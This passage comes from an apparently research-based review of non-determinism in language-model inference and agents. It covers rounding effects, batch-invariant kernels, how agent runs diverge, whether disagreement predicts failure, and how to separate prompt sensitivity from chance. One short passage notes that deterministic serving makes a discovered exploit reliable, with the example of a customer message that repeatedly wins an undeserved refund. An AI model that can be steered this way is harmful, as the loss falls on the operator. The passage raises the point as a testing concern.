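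Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably affects text at temperatures above zero too. It does if the seed is fixed, because rounding can shift the boundary between two tokens enough for the same random number to select a different one. With a fresh seed on each run, rounding adds little to the disagreement that sampling already causes, so it matters most when the temperature is zero or the seed is fixed. For example, if a token's probability varies around 0.5 and averages 0.5, two independent runs disagree at that step exactly as often as they would if the probability stayed at 0.5.

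### From different text to different answers

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, isolated the effect of server load. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Only about 4 percent of the problems with different text also had a different answer. Qwen's overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.7 to 94.0 percent. The models nearly always got these problems right, which leaves less room for an answer to change.

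Results are less consistent on harder problems and with longer reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

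| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of MATH500 accuracy (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500 problems on which the text differed | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first different token (MATH500) | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, which uses more of its bits for precision than BF16 does. The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three answers on a set of 30 problems. On MATH500, nearly every text differed, while accuracy changed by about a point. A steady average can still hide individual answers that flip in opposite directions. The length of the reasoning also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem in BF16, which by itself could change what an agent's operator pays.

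These comparisons were between set-ups, so they show what might happen when a provider moves a request to different hardware, but they probably overstate the variation on one machine. Yuan and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that low precision makes results less stable at temperature 0.7. With 64 runs per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied across six set-ups by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, although BF16, the lower precision, was expected to vary more. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points (√(0.25 / 1,920)).

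Hosted models also vary for reasons that outsiders cannot inspect. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst runs.

The 70-point gap often quoted from the same study is between the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one of ten runs and the share it answered correctly in all ten. On college mathematics, Mixtral's shares were 75 percent and 3 percent. These are the pass@10 and pass^10 described earlier, and no single run scored either figure.

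Here too, answers varied less than wording. On a logic task, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 percent of questions, but the same text on only 36.8 percent. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time on half of the questions. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, though Llama-3-8B became deterministic when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. The hosted models they tested are now old, and the size of the effect may differ on current services.

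### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order every time. A batch-invariant kernel always computes, for example, (a + b) + (c + d), however many requests share the batch. When Horace He switched to such kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

This approach is slower because the fast kernels get part of their speed from adapting to the batch. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with He's version. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon adopted the approach (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. The slowdown can be worse when only some requests need deterministic output. With 11 requests running together,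 switching on the mode because one of them needed it cut the whole batch's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42 lets the server run at full speed and checks the result afterwards. The steps are as follows:

1. The model writes a stretch of tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch it happens to be in.
2. The server replays that stretch through the same model in a block of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. Replaying is cheap because the model can process the whole stretch at once, whereas it has to write tokens one by one.
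3. If every token matches, the server releases them to the user.
4. At the first mismatch, the server discards the rest of the stretch, substitutes the token from the replay and continues from there.

The server also overwrites its stored intermediate results with those from the replay, since otherwise a small rounding difference could remain and change a later token. Such changes are rare enough for this method to work, and more than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. Customers who don't need repeatability skip the check. With one deterministic request among 11, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

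Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch the same size by padding it with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix the few settings that vary with the batch. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source server. In their tests it was also faster than LLM-42 for live chat traffic, even when LLM-42 had to make only 2 percent of requests repeatable. Each of these teams measured its own system against rivals, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the slowdown from making output repeatable does seem to be shrinking quickly.

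The existing deterministic modes work better on some models than on others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if the same prompt and sampler starting state always give scores identical to the last bit. On Llama-3.1-8B, the modes in vLLM and SGLang mostly passed. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations they tried failed every type of test at least once, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when just the batch changed. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the token unchanged, so users would see fewer differences than these failures suggest. Qin and colleagues also point out that their definition does not cover correctness.

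### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model defines a distribution over outputs, and a single fixed output per prompt hides that distribution. A safety tester who sees only the most probable answer will miss a dangerous one that appears in 1 of 100 runs. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare them also need the samples to differ.

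These are good objections to relying on greedy decoding but much weaker ones to repeatable arithmetic, because a server can add numbers in a fixed order and still sample at temperature 1. Xin and colleagues did this with 512 seeded answers, and every one came out identical when the surrounding batch changed. A tester can draw 100 answers with 100 seeds and reproduce a dangerous one for whoever has to fix the problem. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from rounding noise, but the harms they report come mostly from removing the sampling. Rounding noise would be a poor substitute for sampling because it depends on how busy the server is and changes little except the choice between nearly tied tokens.

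Despite this reply, they are still right that determinism makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it. If the shop keeps both the arithmetic and the seed constant, a customer who discovers a message that wins an undeserved refund can send it again and again.

### From a changed token to a changed action

These experiments compared scores, texts, and answers to set questions. None gave the model a tool that moves money or changes a record, so it is unclear how easily the differences they found would lead to a different consequential action. Yuan and colleagues note that replacing "the" with "that" need not change whether an answer is correct. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) draws a related distinction between technical non-determinism and non-deterministic behaviour of the process around the model. If the shop's payment system checks every refund against the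 policy, the agent's text can vary a good deal without changing who gets paid.

However, an agent calls its model many times in one run. If rounding changed the chosen action in 1 percent of calls, independently, about 18 percent of 20-call runs would contain at least one changed action (1 − 0.99²⁰). Some changes, such as reading two files in the opposite order, would have no lasting effect, while others would change the rest of the run. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and we can't estimate the real rate from the mathematics problems. That requires rerunning whole agents at temperature zero and comparing their actions, which researchers have done with coding and trading agents.

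## Step-by-step comparisons: where runs part and what disagreement predicts

The agent in Mehta's question-answering study has tools to search ten short documents by keyword, retrieve one by title, and finish with an answer. Two of the documents contain the facts it needs, and the other eight are distractors.

Suppose an agent is asked where the director of a certain film was born. In one run, it searches for the film's title, finds the film's page, reads the director's name there and searches for that name next. In another, it searches for "film director born", gets the pages of two other directors and has to choose between reading one of them and searching again, a choice that never comes up in the first run. Both runs use the same model and settings, but by the third step the model is working from different text.

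### Compounding, and runs that rejoin

Even a small chance of disagreement at each step makes two runs likely to differ somewhere in a long task. If two runs agree at each of 24 steps with probability 0.95, they agree at all 24 with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent.

This calculation assumes that agreement at one step doesn't change the probability of agreement at the next, and that this probability is 0.95 for every task. If runs always agree on half the tasks and agree with probability 0.90 per step on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but 54 percent of pairs of runs agree at every step.

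Real steps aren't independent either. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work with calendars, spreadsheets and other everyday software. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. Calls to tools outside the list came in clusters. One such call raised the chance that the next call would also be outside the list by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1 percent.

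In the 29 percent figure, a pair of runs also counts as permanently different after one mismatch, even though the runs can converge again. For example, if one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, both can end with the same bookings.

Runs can also rejoin after a false start. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, such as "let me try a different approach". In one run, the agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for a laureate's headmaster, then for both together, and reached the page on Francis L. Bartels at the fifth step. A run that began with the Nobel Prize could easily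 have reached the same page.

A bad search only adds text to the model's input, but deleting a file or refunding the wrong customer also changes the environment for every later step. Li and colleagues found fewer changes of direction on command-line tasks than on web research, which fits this explanation.

How much an early failure hurts a run also depends on whether later stages need the failed one. In a long office task described in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), most agents stopped after failing at the event-ticketing stage, but one run carried on with the stages that didn't depend on it and earned 19 of 28 points.

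### Where runs first differ

The latest version of Mehta's study covers 8,000 runs, ten per question for each model. By the second step, the ten runs had diverged on 50.5 percent of questions for Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4 to 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The figure across all four models was 18.8 percent.

Only the first version, which covered 3,000 runs and three models, reported that 69 percent of divergence occurred at the second step. The figure is for Llama alone, on the 86 questions where its runs diverged.

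The first difference between runs tends to come early partly because many runs are being compared. Suppose each of ten runs independently takes the usual action with probability 0.95 at every step. The probability that all ten do so at any given step is 0.60, so 64 percent of questions will show a difference by the second step, even though runs are no more likely to differ at that step than at any other.

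Yagubyan found that 60 percent of first differences came in the first two steps of office-style tasks, and recommends monitoring those steps. But the runs averaged only about two tool calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so there was little room for a first difference to come later. (In coding runs, which are much longer, Bjarnason and colleagues found the first different token within the first 1 percent of the text.)

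An early difference also does little to predict whether a run will fail. Researchers usually measure such predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing scores 0.5. In Mehta's data, predicting whether the majority answer would be right from agreement at the second step gave an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the model.

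Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which holds difficulty fixed. Runs that began with the less common choice of tool succeeded 51 percent of the time, about as often as the others. Successful and failed runs stayed equally close to the usual set of tools through the first half, and differed clearly only near the end.

Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The drift seems real, but the causal claim is harder to accept, because an agent that is already failing may start trying unusual tools. Lee grants that some unmeasured factor could produce both the drift and the failure. The comparison also covers only tool names, so it would miss an error such as searching for the wrong person with the right tool.

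Mehta also reran 20 of the questions five times each at temperature zero. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro followed a single sequence of actions per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences and Llama 2.3. At temperature 0.7, Llama had averaged 3.3 on the same questions. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the four models.

The first version reported that Llama was 5.4 points more accurate at temperature zero than at 0.7. But its figure for 0.7 was identical to the average over all 100 questions, so it probably compared different sets of questions. When the latest version compared the two temperatures on the same 20 questions, Llama scored 82 percent at both.

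A sampling setting initially made Gemini look almost perfectly consistent at temperature 0.7, with identical actions in more than 99 percent of runs. Mehta found that the hosted service didn't fully apply the temperature unless that setting, top-p, was below 1. After that correction, Gemini averaged 3.2 sequences per question.

### Does disagreement predict error, or mark hard questions?

Agents are right more often on questions where their runs agree. The table shows how often the majority answer was right in the latest version of Mehta's study, calculated from its published shares. A question is consistent if its ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they produced at least four. The number of questions is in brackets.

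| Model | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% (155) | 66% (32) |
| GPT-5 | 87% (141) | 52% (29) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% (122) | 42% (66) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% (61) | 73% (104) |

The first version reported a larger gap, with 80 to 92 percent accuracy on consistent questions and 25 to 60 percent on inconsistent ones. It averaged accuracy over single runs and counted only questions with six or more sequences as inconsistent, which selects more extreme cases.

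Either way, question difficulty could explain the gap. A hard question may make an agent's runs disagree and also make its answers wrong, in which case disagreement is only a sign of difficulty. To test this, Mehta scored each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models and compared consistent with inconsistent questions within each difficulty band. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a positive number means the consistent questions had higher accuracy.

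| Difficulty (questions) | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

Most of the gaps shrink, and some disappear or reverse. Many are also based on very few questions. Llama, for example, had only six consistent questions in the medium band.

Mehta's other test uses all the questions at once. After adjustment for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta reports that the association still holds for three of the four models. All three correlations are significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, but only Gemini's remains significant after a standard correction for running four tests. A correlation of −0.16 also accounts for less than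 3 percent of the remaining variation.

The control for difficulty may be slightly too strict, because each model's own answers make up a quarter of the difficulty score. Even so, difficulty seems to explain much of the original gap, and the remaining gap varies a lot between models.

Agreement between runs is least reassuring on hard questions. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model answered a hard question consistently, its majority answer was marked wrong. Some high failure rate is inevitable here, since "hard" means that fewer than 40 percent of runs were right. Mehta attributes the reversed gaps in the hard band to the kind of strict marking already described, and all four gaps become positive under a more lenient rule. Of the 69 inconsistent cases, 27 included at least one correct run, since an agent that keeps changing its approach will sometimes find the right one.

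For some agents, disagreement may be unrelated to task difficulty. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier systems were roughly as consistent on hard tasks as on easy and medium ones. This result doesn't contradict Mehta's, because it concerns whether an agent behaves similarly across different tasks. However, the paper explicitly draws no early warning from it.

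Another problem is that a question's disagreement score is the same for all its runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as a risk score without using any information from the run itself.

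The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the score ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, so each counts as half. The score ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which looks excellent, but within either task it is 0.5 because all the pairs tie.

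The same thing happened across 80,036 coding runs, where a score based only on each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor based on the first five turns of each run reached 0.69 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues pooled all the runs, but only 0.54 when they compared runs of the same model on the same task. They estimate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

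Disagreement can therefore help an operator decide which cases to distrust, and perhaps send to a person, even if it is mostly a measure of difficulty. But it can't identify the bad run. (Whether one run's answer departs from the majority is a property of that run, and voting relies on it.)

Disagreement also takes several runs to measure. Li and colleagues ran web-research agents eight times per question and tried ten measures of disagreement. One of the better ones, based on the variety of answers, had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84. The confidence an agent stated at the end of a single run scored between 0.74 and 0.92, and it beat every measure of disagreement on two of the three benchmarks. But halfway through a run, confidence was also nearly useless, with an average AUROC of about 0.60, which makes sense if the agent is likely to abandon its current line of search.

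### When the tool matches and the argument doesn't

Agreement on tools may be a better predictor of success. In Yagubyan's 1,140 runs, agreement averaged 0.87 on tools and their order but 0.69 on arguments. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how well their runs agreed on tools. The agents got 90 percent of runs right in the high-agreement group and 61 percent in the low-agreement group. Agreement on arguments had no significant relation to success.

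The grading favoured this result because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. An agent that sometimes leaves one out will therefore have lower agreement on tools and lower accuracy by definition. The study also lacks a control for difficulty comparable to Mehta's.

The null result for arguments also doesn't rule out that they matter as much as tools. The correlation with success was 0.12, and its reported p-value of 0.31 implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.11 to 0.34, which includes the correlation of 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tools.

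Average agreement on tools can miss serious errors and penalise harmless differences. In one of the simplest tasks, the agent has to find Alice's email address and send her the message "Meeting moved to 3pm tomorrow." If one run looks up Alice and writes to her, while another looks up Bob by mistake and writes to him, their agreement on tools is a perfect 1 because both use the same two tools in the same order. A third run that looks up Alice twice before writing to her would do no harm, but its agreement with the correct run would be only 0.67. Yagubyan's proposed monitor, which compares the first two tool calls with those of a reference run, would also miss the misdirected email if it checked only the names of the tools.

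A tool call's arguments often determine who receives something and how much. If the shop's agent enters a refund of $400 instead of $40, the wrong amount goes straight to the customer's account, even though the list of tools called is unchanged. An extra look at the refund policy changes the list but does almost no harm.

A useful comparison has to weigh differences by their effects. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* with an automatic test of whether two actions agree in meaning. Equivalent actions get a distance of 0, unclear cases 0.5, and incompatible actions 1. Two calls to the same tool count as incompatible if their arguments lead to different outcomes. This scoring is closer to what an operator cares about, but a refund that is wrong by $1 and one that is wrong by $1,000 could both score 1.

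Some variation in arguments comes from vagueness in the request. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on the clearly specified ones. Several different calls would be reasonable responses to such a request.

### Runs that never reach a verdict

Sometimes runs differ because one doesn't finish. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) describe a system that tests a car's touchscreen by looking at screenshots and tapping. The system reports OK if a function works and BUG if it finds a fault. A run that uses up its steps or retries ends in ERROR. They ran six test scenarios five times each on real hardware, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

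| Scenario | Correct verdict | OK | BUG | ERROR | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Bluetooth switch | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| System settings | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| Seats app search | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Language selection | BUG | 0 | 5 | 0 | 67 |
| Wi-Fi access point | OK | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80 |

Of the 30 runs, 24 ended with the correct verdict. Four of the other six stopped without a verdict, so the main difference between runs was whether they finished. But some runs that reached a verdict disagreed about the Wi-Fi access point: one reported that it worked, and two reported a fault that didn't exist. This contradicts Azevedo and colleagues' own claim that runs which reach a verdict never conflict.

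An unfinished run is usually less dangerous than a false verdict because somebody can see that it failed. But it can still do harm if the agent acts on the world before it stops. If a refund agent stops after paying the customer but before recording the payment, a rerun could pay the customer twice.

Longer scenarios tended to be less stable, as the compounding calculation would suggest. Language selection was a clear exception. Its runs varied most in length, with a standard deviation of 18 model calls, but all five reported the fault. The system offered no alternative language to select, so runs that took different routes through the menus reached the same result.

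### What six scenarios or 19 tasks can establish

One pair of differing runs proves that an agent can vary on a fixed input. Small artificial tests are well suited to showing this because the researcher controls everything around the model. Yagubyan's tools are simulated, so they can't cause the first difference between two runs. A single case can also refute a general rule. Language selection had long runs but stable verdicts, so long runs don't always make verdicts unstable.

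Yagubyan's result for vague requests comes from only four tasks, so it is a weak estimate of how often agents vary in practice. If one task had scored 0.40 higher on arguments, the average would have risen from 0.52 to 0.62. More runs of the same four tasks wouldn't make the average less sensitive to which tasks were chosen.

Agents probably also look more consistent with simulated tools than they would with live ones, as Yagubyan acknowledges, because real search results and calendars change between runs. Mehta's agents could only read a fixed set of documents and answer, so they could not move money or alter a record by mistake.

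Perfect scores in small samples deserve particular caution. Azevedo and colleagues describe fault detection as perfectly stable, but they repeated only one faulty scenario. Five detections in five runs are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a system that misses that fault 45 percent of the time. They also ran a set of 30 scenarios once each, and the same model caught three of the five known faults. The system caught all five only after a stronger model retried the scenarios that had ended in BUG or ERROR.

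## Rewording experiments: separating prompt sensitivity from chance

An engineer at the shop sends the refund agent the same case twice, worded "Please refund me" and then "I want my money back". The agent pays the first and denies the second. This difference could be due to chance. The agent pays with probability 0.80, so it takes different actions in about a third of pairs of runs even when the wording stays the same. A test with one run per wording would therefore make about a third of such requests look sensitive to wording, even if wording had no effect.

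In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents a folder of public-service records and the open instruction "Do what you want." Llama-3.1-8B produced something (a file, or a task it set itself) in 8 of 15 runs. It did so in 8 of 10 runs with one rewording of the instruction and in all 10 with another. These higher rates may not reflect prompt sensitivity, because the agent also produced something in all 15 runs when they repeated the original instruction with the same 15 seeds. Random sampling alone would rarely produce such a large difference between two batches with the same wording, so something in the hosted service may have changed between them.

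### Splitting the variance

Score a run 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_w be the probability of paying under wording w. The variance of the score over all wordings and runs has two parts:

Var(score) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first part is the average variance within a wording, which would appear in reruns of the same prompt. The second is prompt sensitivity, the variance between the wordings' averages. The table applies the formula to three imaginary agents, assuming half of the customers use wording A and half use wording B.

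| | No effect of wording | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of paying under A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Probability of paying under B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average variance within a wording | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Variance between wording averages | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance that a run of A and a run of B differ | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
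| Chance that two runs of one wording differ | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The total is the same for all three agents because it depends only on the overall rate of payment, which is 80 percent. Comparing one run of A with one run of B also barely distinguishes the agents. The gap between the last two rows does distinguish them. It equals (p_A − p_B)², which comes to 0, 0.04 and 0.16.

In practice the engineer has to estimate these probabilities. Suppose the agent pays in 9 of 10 runs under A and 7 of 10 under B. The variance between the two observed rates is 0.01, but some of that is luck, because ten runs measure each rate only roughly. Subtracting the expected luck gives

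between-wording variance ≈ ¼ × [(r_A − r_B)² − (s_A² + s_B²)/n]

where r is the observed rate, n is the number of runs per wording, and s² = r(1 − r) × n/(n − 1) is the sample variance. Here that is ¼ × [0.04 − (0.10 + 0.233)/10], or about 0.0017, so five-sixths of the apparent effect has gone. An agent that pays 80 percent of the time under both wordings would show a gap at least this wide in about 39 percent of such tests. With 100 runs per wording and the same observed rates, the estimate would be 0.009.

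In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half of the variance in a model's benchmark results to typos, padding, rewording and similar changes. They acknowledge that this figure is an upper bound because they ran each version of a question only once, so it includes any variation between runs.

### Several wordings, several runs of each

To separate prompt sensitivity from chance, a researcher needs to run each of several wordings several times, on the same task and from the same starting state. For the refund agent, this means restoring the order database before every run. Alternating the wordings over the same period is also safer, because a change in the hosted service then affects all of them equally.

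Kozachek and Srivastava's own data show a fairly convincing effect of this kind. They ran Llama ten times in each of four scenarios with the instruction "No task has been assigned to you", and again with "There is currently no task for you to complete". Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs with the first wording and 32 of 40 with the second, and the second had the higher count in all four scenarios. By the formula above, wording accounts for about 14 percent of the total variance, and the rest is variation among runs with the same wording.

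Rewording a prompt can change results much more than rerunning it does, or too little to detect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate a robot's progress on an instructed task. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeats of an unchanged instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift across 262 paraphrased decision prompts, each run four times.

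*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test with three runs per wording. Every wording that asked agents to consider multiple approaches made them reason more, by a factor of 3.0 for a concise version and 6.7 for a verbose one. Neutral text of matching length had almost no effect.

### Rewriting the code around a bug

A coding agent's input also includes the code it reads. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code around 54 software issues without changing what the programs do. They swapped the branches of conditions, renamed variables and inserted code that never runs. Each agent worked on the original code 20 times and on 20 rewritten versions once each, so this experiment does have a baseline of unchanged reruns.

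The success rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The fall was statistically significant in 6 of them, while chance alone would produce fewer than one significant fall. The largest average fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple scaffold. Robustness also depended on the scaffold. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with the simple scaffold and 5.5 with another.

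The evidence about individual issues is much weaker. Only 14 of 432 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about 22 at a 5 percent error rate. Still, a few of the drops, including one of 50 points, are too large to attribute to chance.

Mahmud and colleagues show that running each rewritten version only once is the best way to measure the average effect, for the same reason that adding tasks helps more than rerunning each one. But this design can't measure how much success varies from one rewritten version to another.

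### Changing how a patient writes

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages and case descriptions to swap the patient's gender, remove signs of it, or make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models, all now fairly old, then triaged each case by deciding whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians made the same decisions, with three judging each version and none seeing more than one version of a case.

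On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5 percent). Rewording the cases in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

Gourabathina and colleagues queried each model three times on each version of a message and kept the majority decision. They do not report how often a second set of three queries on the unchanged message would have given a different decision, so it is unclear how many individual changes of decision were due to the rewriting. The fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to chance, because rerunning an unchanged message does not change the expected accuracy.

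Some rewrites may have altered the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8. The comparison with physicians is partly circular, since the filter discards the cases where their majority decision changed. But the filter is a sensible check on the rewrites, and DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen had large drops even on the cases that passed it.

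### Asking for a letter or for prose

Benchmarks often make a model choose a letter from A to D, whereas a patient would expect an answer in sentences. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, compared the two formats on an asthma emergency, running each model 25 times per format. All five models recommended emergency care in every run when they answered in prose. When they had to pick a letter, the two Claude models still did so every time, but GPT-5.2 did so in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. For those three models, the gap between formats is too large for chance variation between reruns to explain.

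It's hard to infer the general direction of the effect from one case. Across 60 cases, six models did better on the same patient-style messages when they had to answer with a letter (84.4 percent) than when they answered in prose (78.7 percent). Each model had only two runs per case, too few to conclude much about any single case, and the analysis doesn't report how much the two runs disagreed.

Part of the difference also comes from scoring. In half of the judgments on the four clearest emergencies, the models' prose answers were scored as less urgent than the correct category. All of those answers counted as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but they typically advised being seen the same day, and often going to the emergency department if a test came back high. A single letter can't express that advice, so asking for one changes the task as well as the wording. Fraile Navarro and colleagues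 accept that their design can't fully separate a change in advice from a change in how it is scored.

### A test that counts chance as inconsistency

In the working paper *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report on two agents given supposedly equivalent versions of software, data and tool-calling tasks, with three runs per version. When only the instruction changed, pairs of runs received the same verdict about 75 to 90 percent of the time. They test whether this agreement is below 100 percent.

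Almost any agent would fail the test of verdicts, because the test doesn't subtract the disagreement among unchanged reruns. If an agent passes a task with probability 0.9 under every wording, it has no prompt sensitivity, but two of its runs will agree only 82 percent of the time (1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A significant result therefore shows that the agent is inconsistent, but not that the wording caused it.

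Their test of action sequences does make the subtraction. It adds the average similarity among runs of the original version to the average similarity among runs of the changed version, then subtracts twice the average similarity between runs of one version and runs of the other. If the change has no effect, the expected result is zero.

Some effects in the paper are large enough to distinguish from chance without a baseline. When the task required structured data in XML instead of JSON, one agent's success rate on tool-calling tasks dropped to 0.1 percent because its model kept writing malformed XML.

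### When a change carries information

Some of the prompts presented as equivalent in Raj and colleagues' appendix differ in meaning. One asks for the colour values of burgundy where the original asked for maroon. Another changes "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" to "At what time was the signing", which could mean the hour. An agent that answers these rewordings differently is responding to a change in meaning.

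Such slips are common enough to matter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a model rewrite their 60 cases under a protocol that forbade adding or removing facts, and a physician still rejected eight rewrites for altering the content or the urgency, including one that had added "I don't have labs". Romanou and colleagues found a much lower rate, with 99.8 percent of judged cases keeping all crucial information. But they tested whether the answer to a set question stayed the same, which is easier to achieve than keeping a patient's message equally urgent.

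Tone is a harder case because a patient who hedges about when the pain began has given less reliable information, and a careful doctor might want to see that patient sooner. Gender changes the probability of some diseases, so Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases containing gender-specific terms before altering the patient's gender. They also concede that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent.

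The same problem occurs with code. Mahmud and colleagues' rewriting sometimes added unused methods named after terms in the bug report. These additions don't change how the program behaves, but a human programmer searching for those terms would also waste time on the unused methods.

Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the action. If the shop's policy depends only on the purchase date, an angry tone should not affect whether the agent pays, but it could reasonably affect whether the agent passes the customer to a human.

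### Why deterministic inference doesn't help

Fixing the arithmetic and removing the random draw makes an agent take the same action every time it receives the same wording, so the variance within a wording falls to zero. Variance between wordings remains because a reworded request is a different input and can lead to a different action.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can even increase the variance between wordings. Suppose an agent must either pay or deny a customer's request, and pays with probability 0.51 under wording A and 0.49 under wording B. With sampling, the variance between wordings is 0.0001 and the variance within them is 0.2499. Under greedy decoding, the agent pays every customer who writes A and denies every customer who writes B, so the total variance is still 0.25 but all of it is between wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares ten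 sampled answers to one wording with temperature-zero answers to 30 wordings, so it may overstate how much wording matters when the model samples normally.

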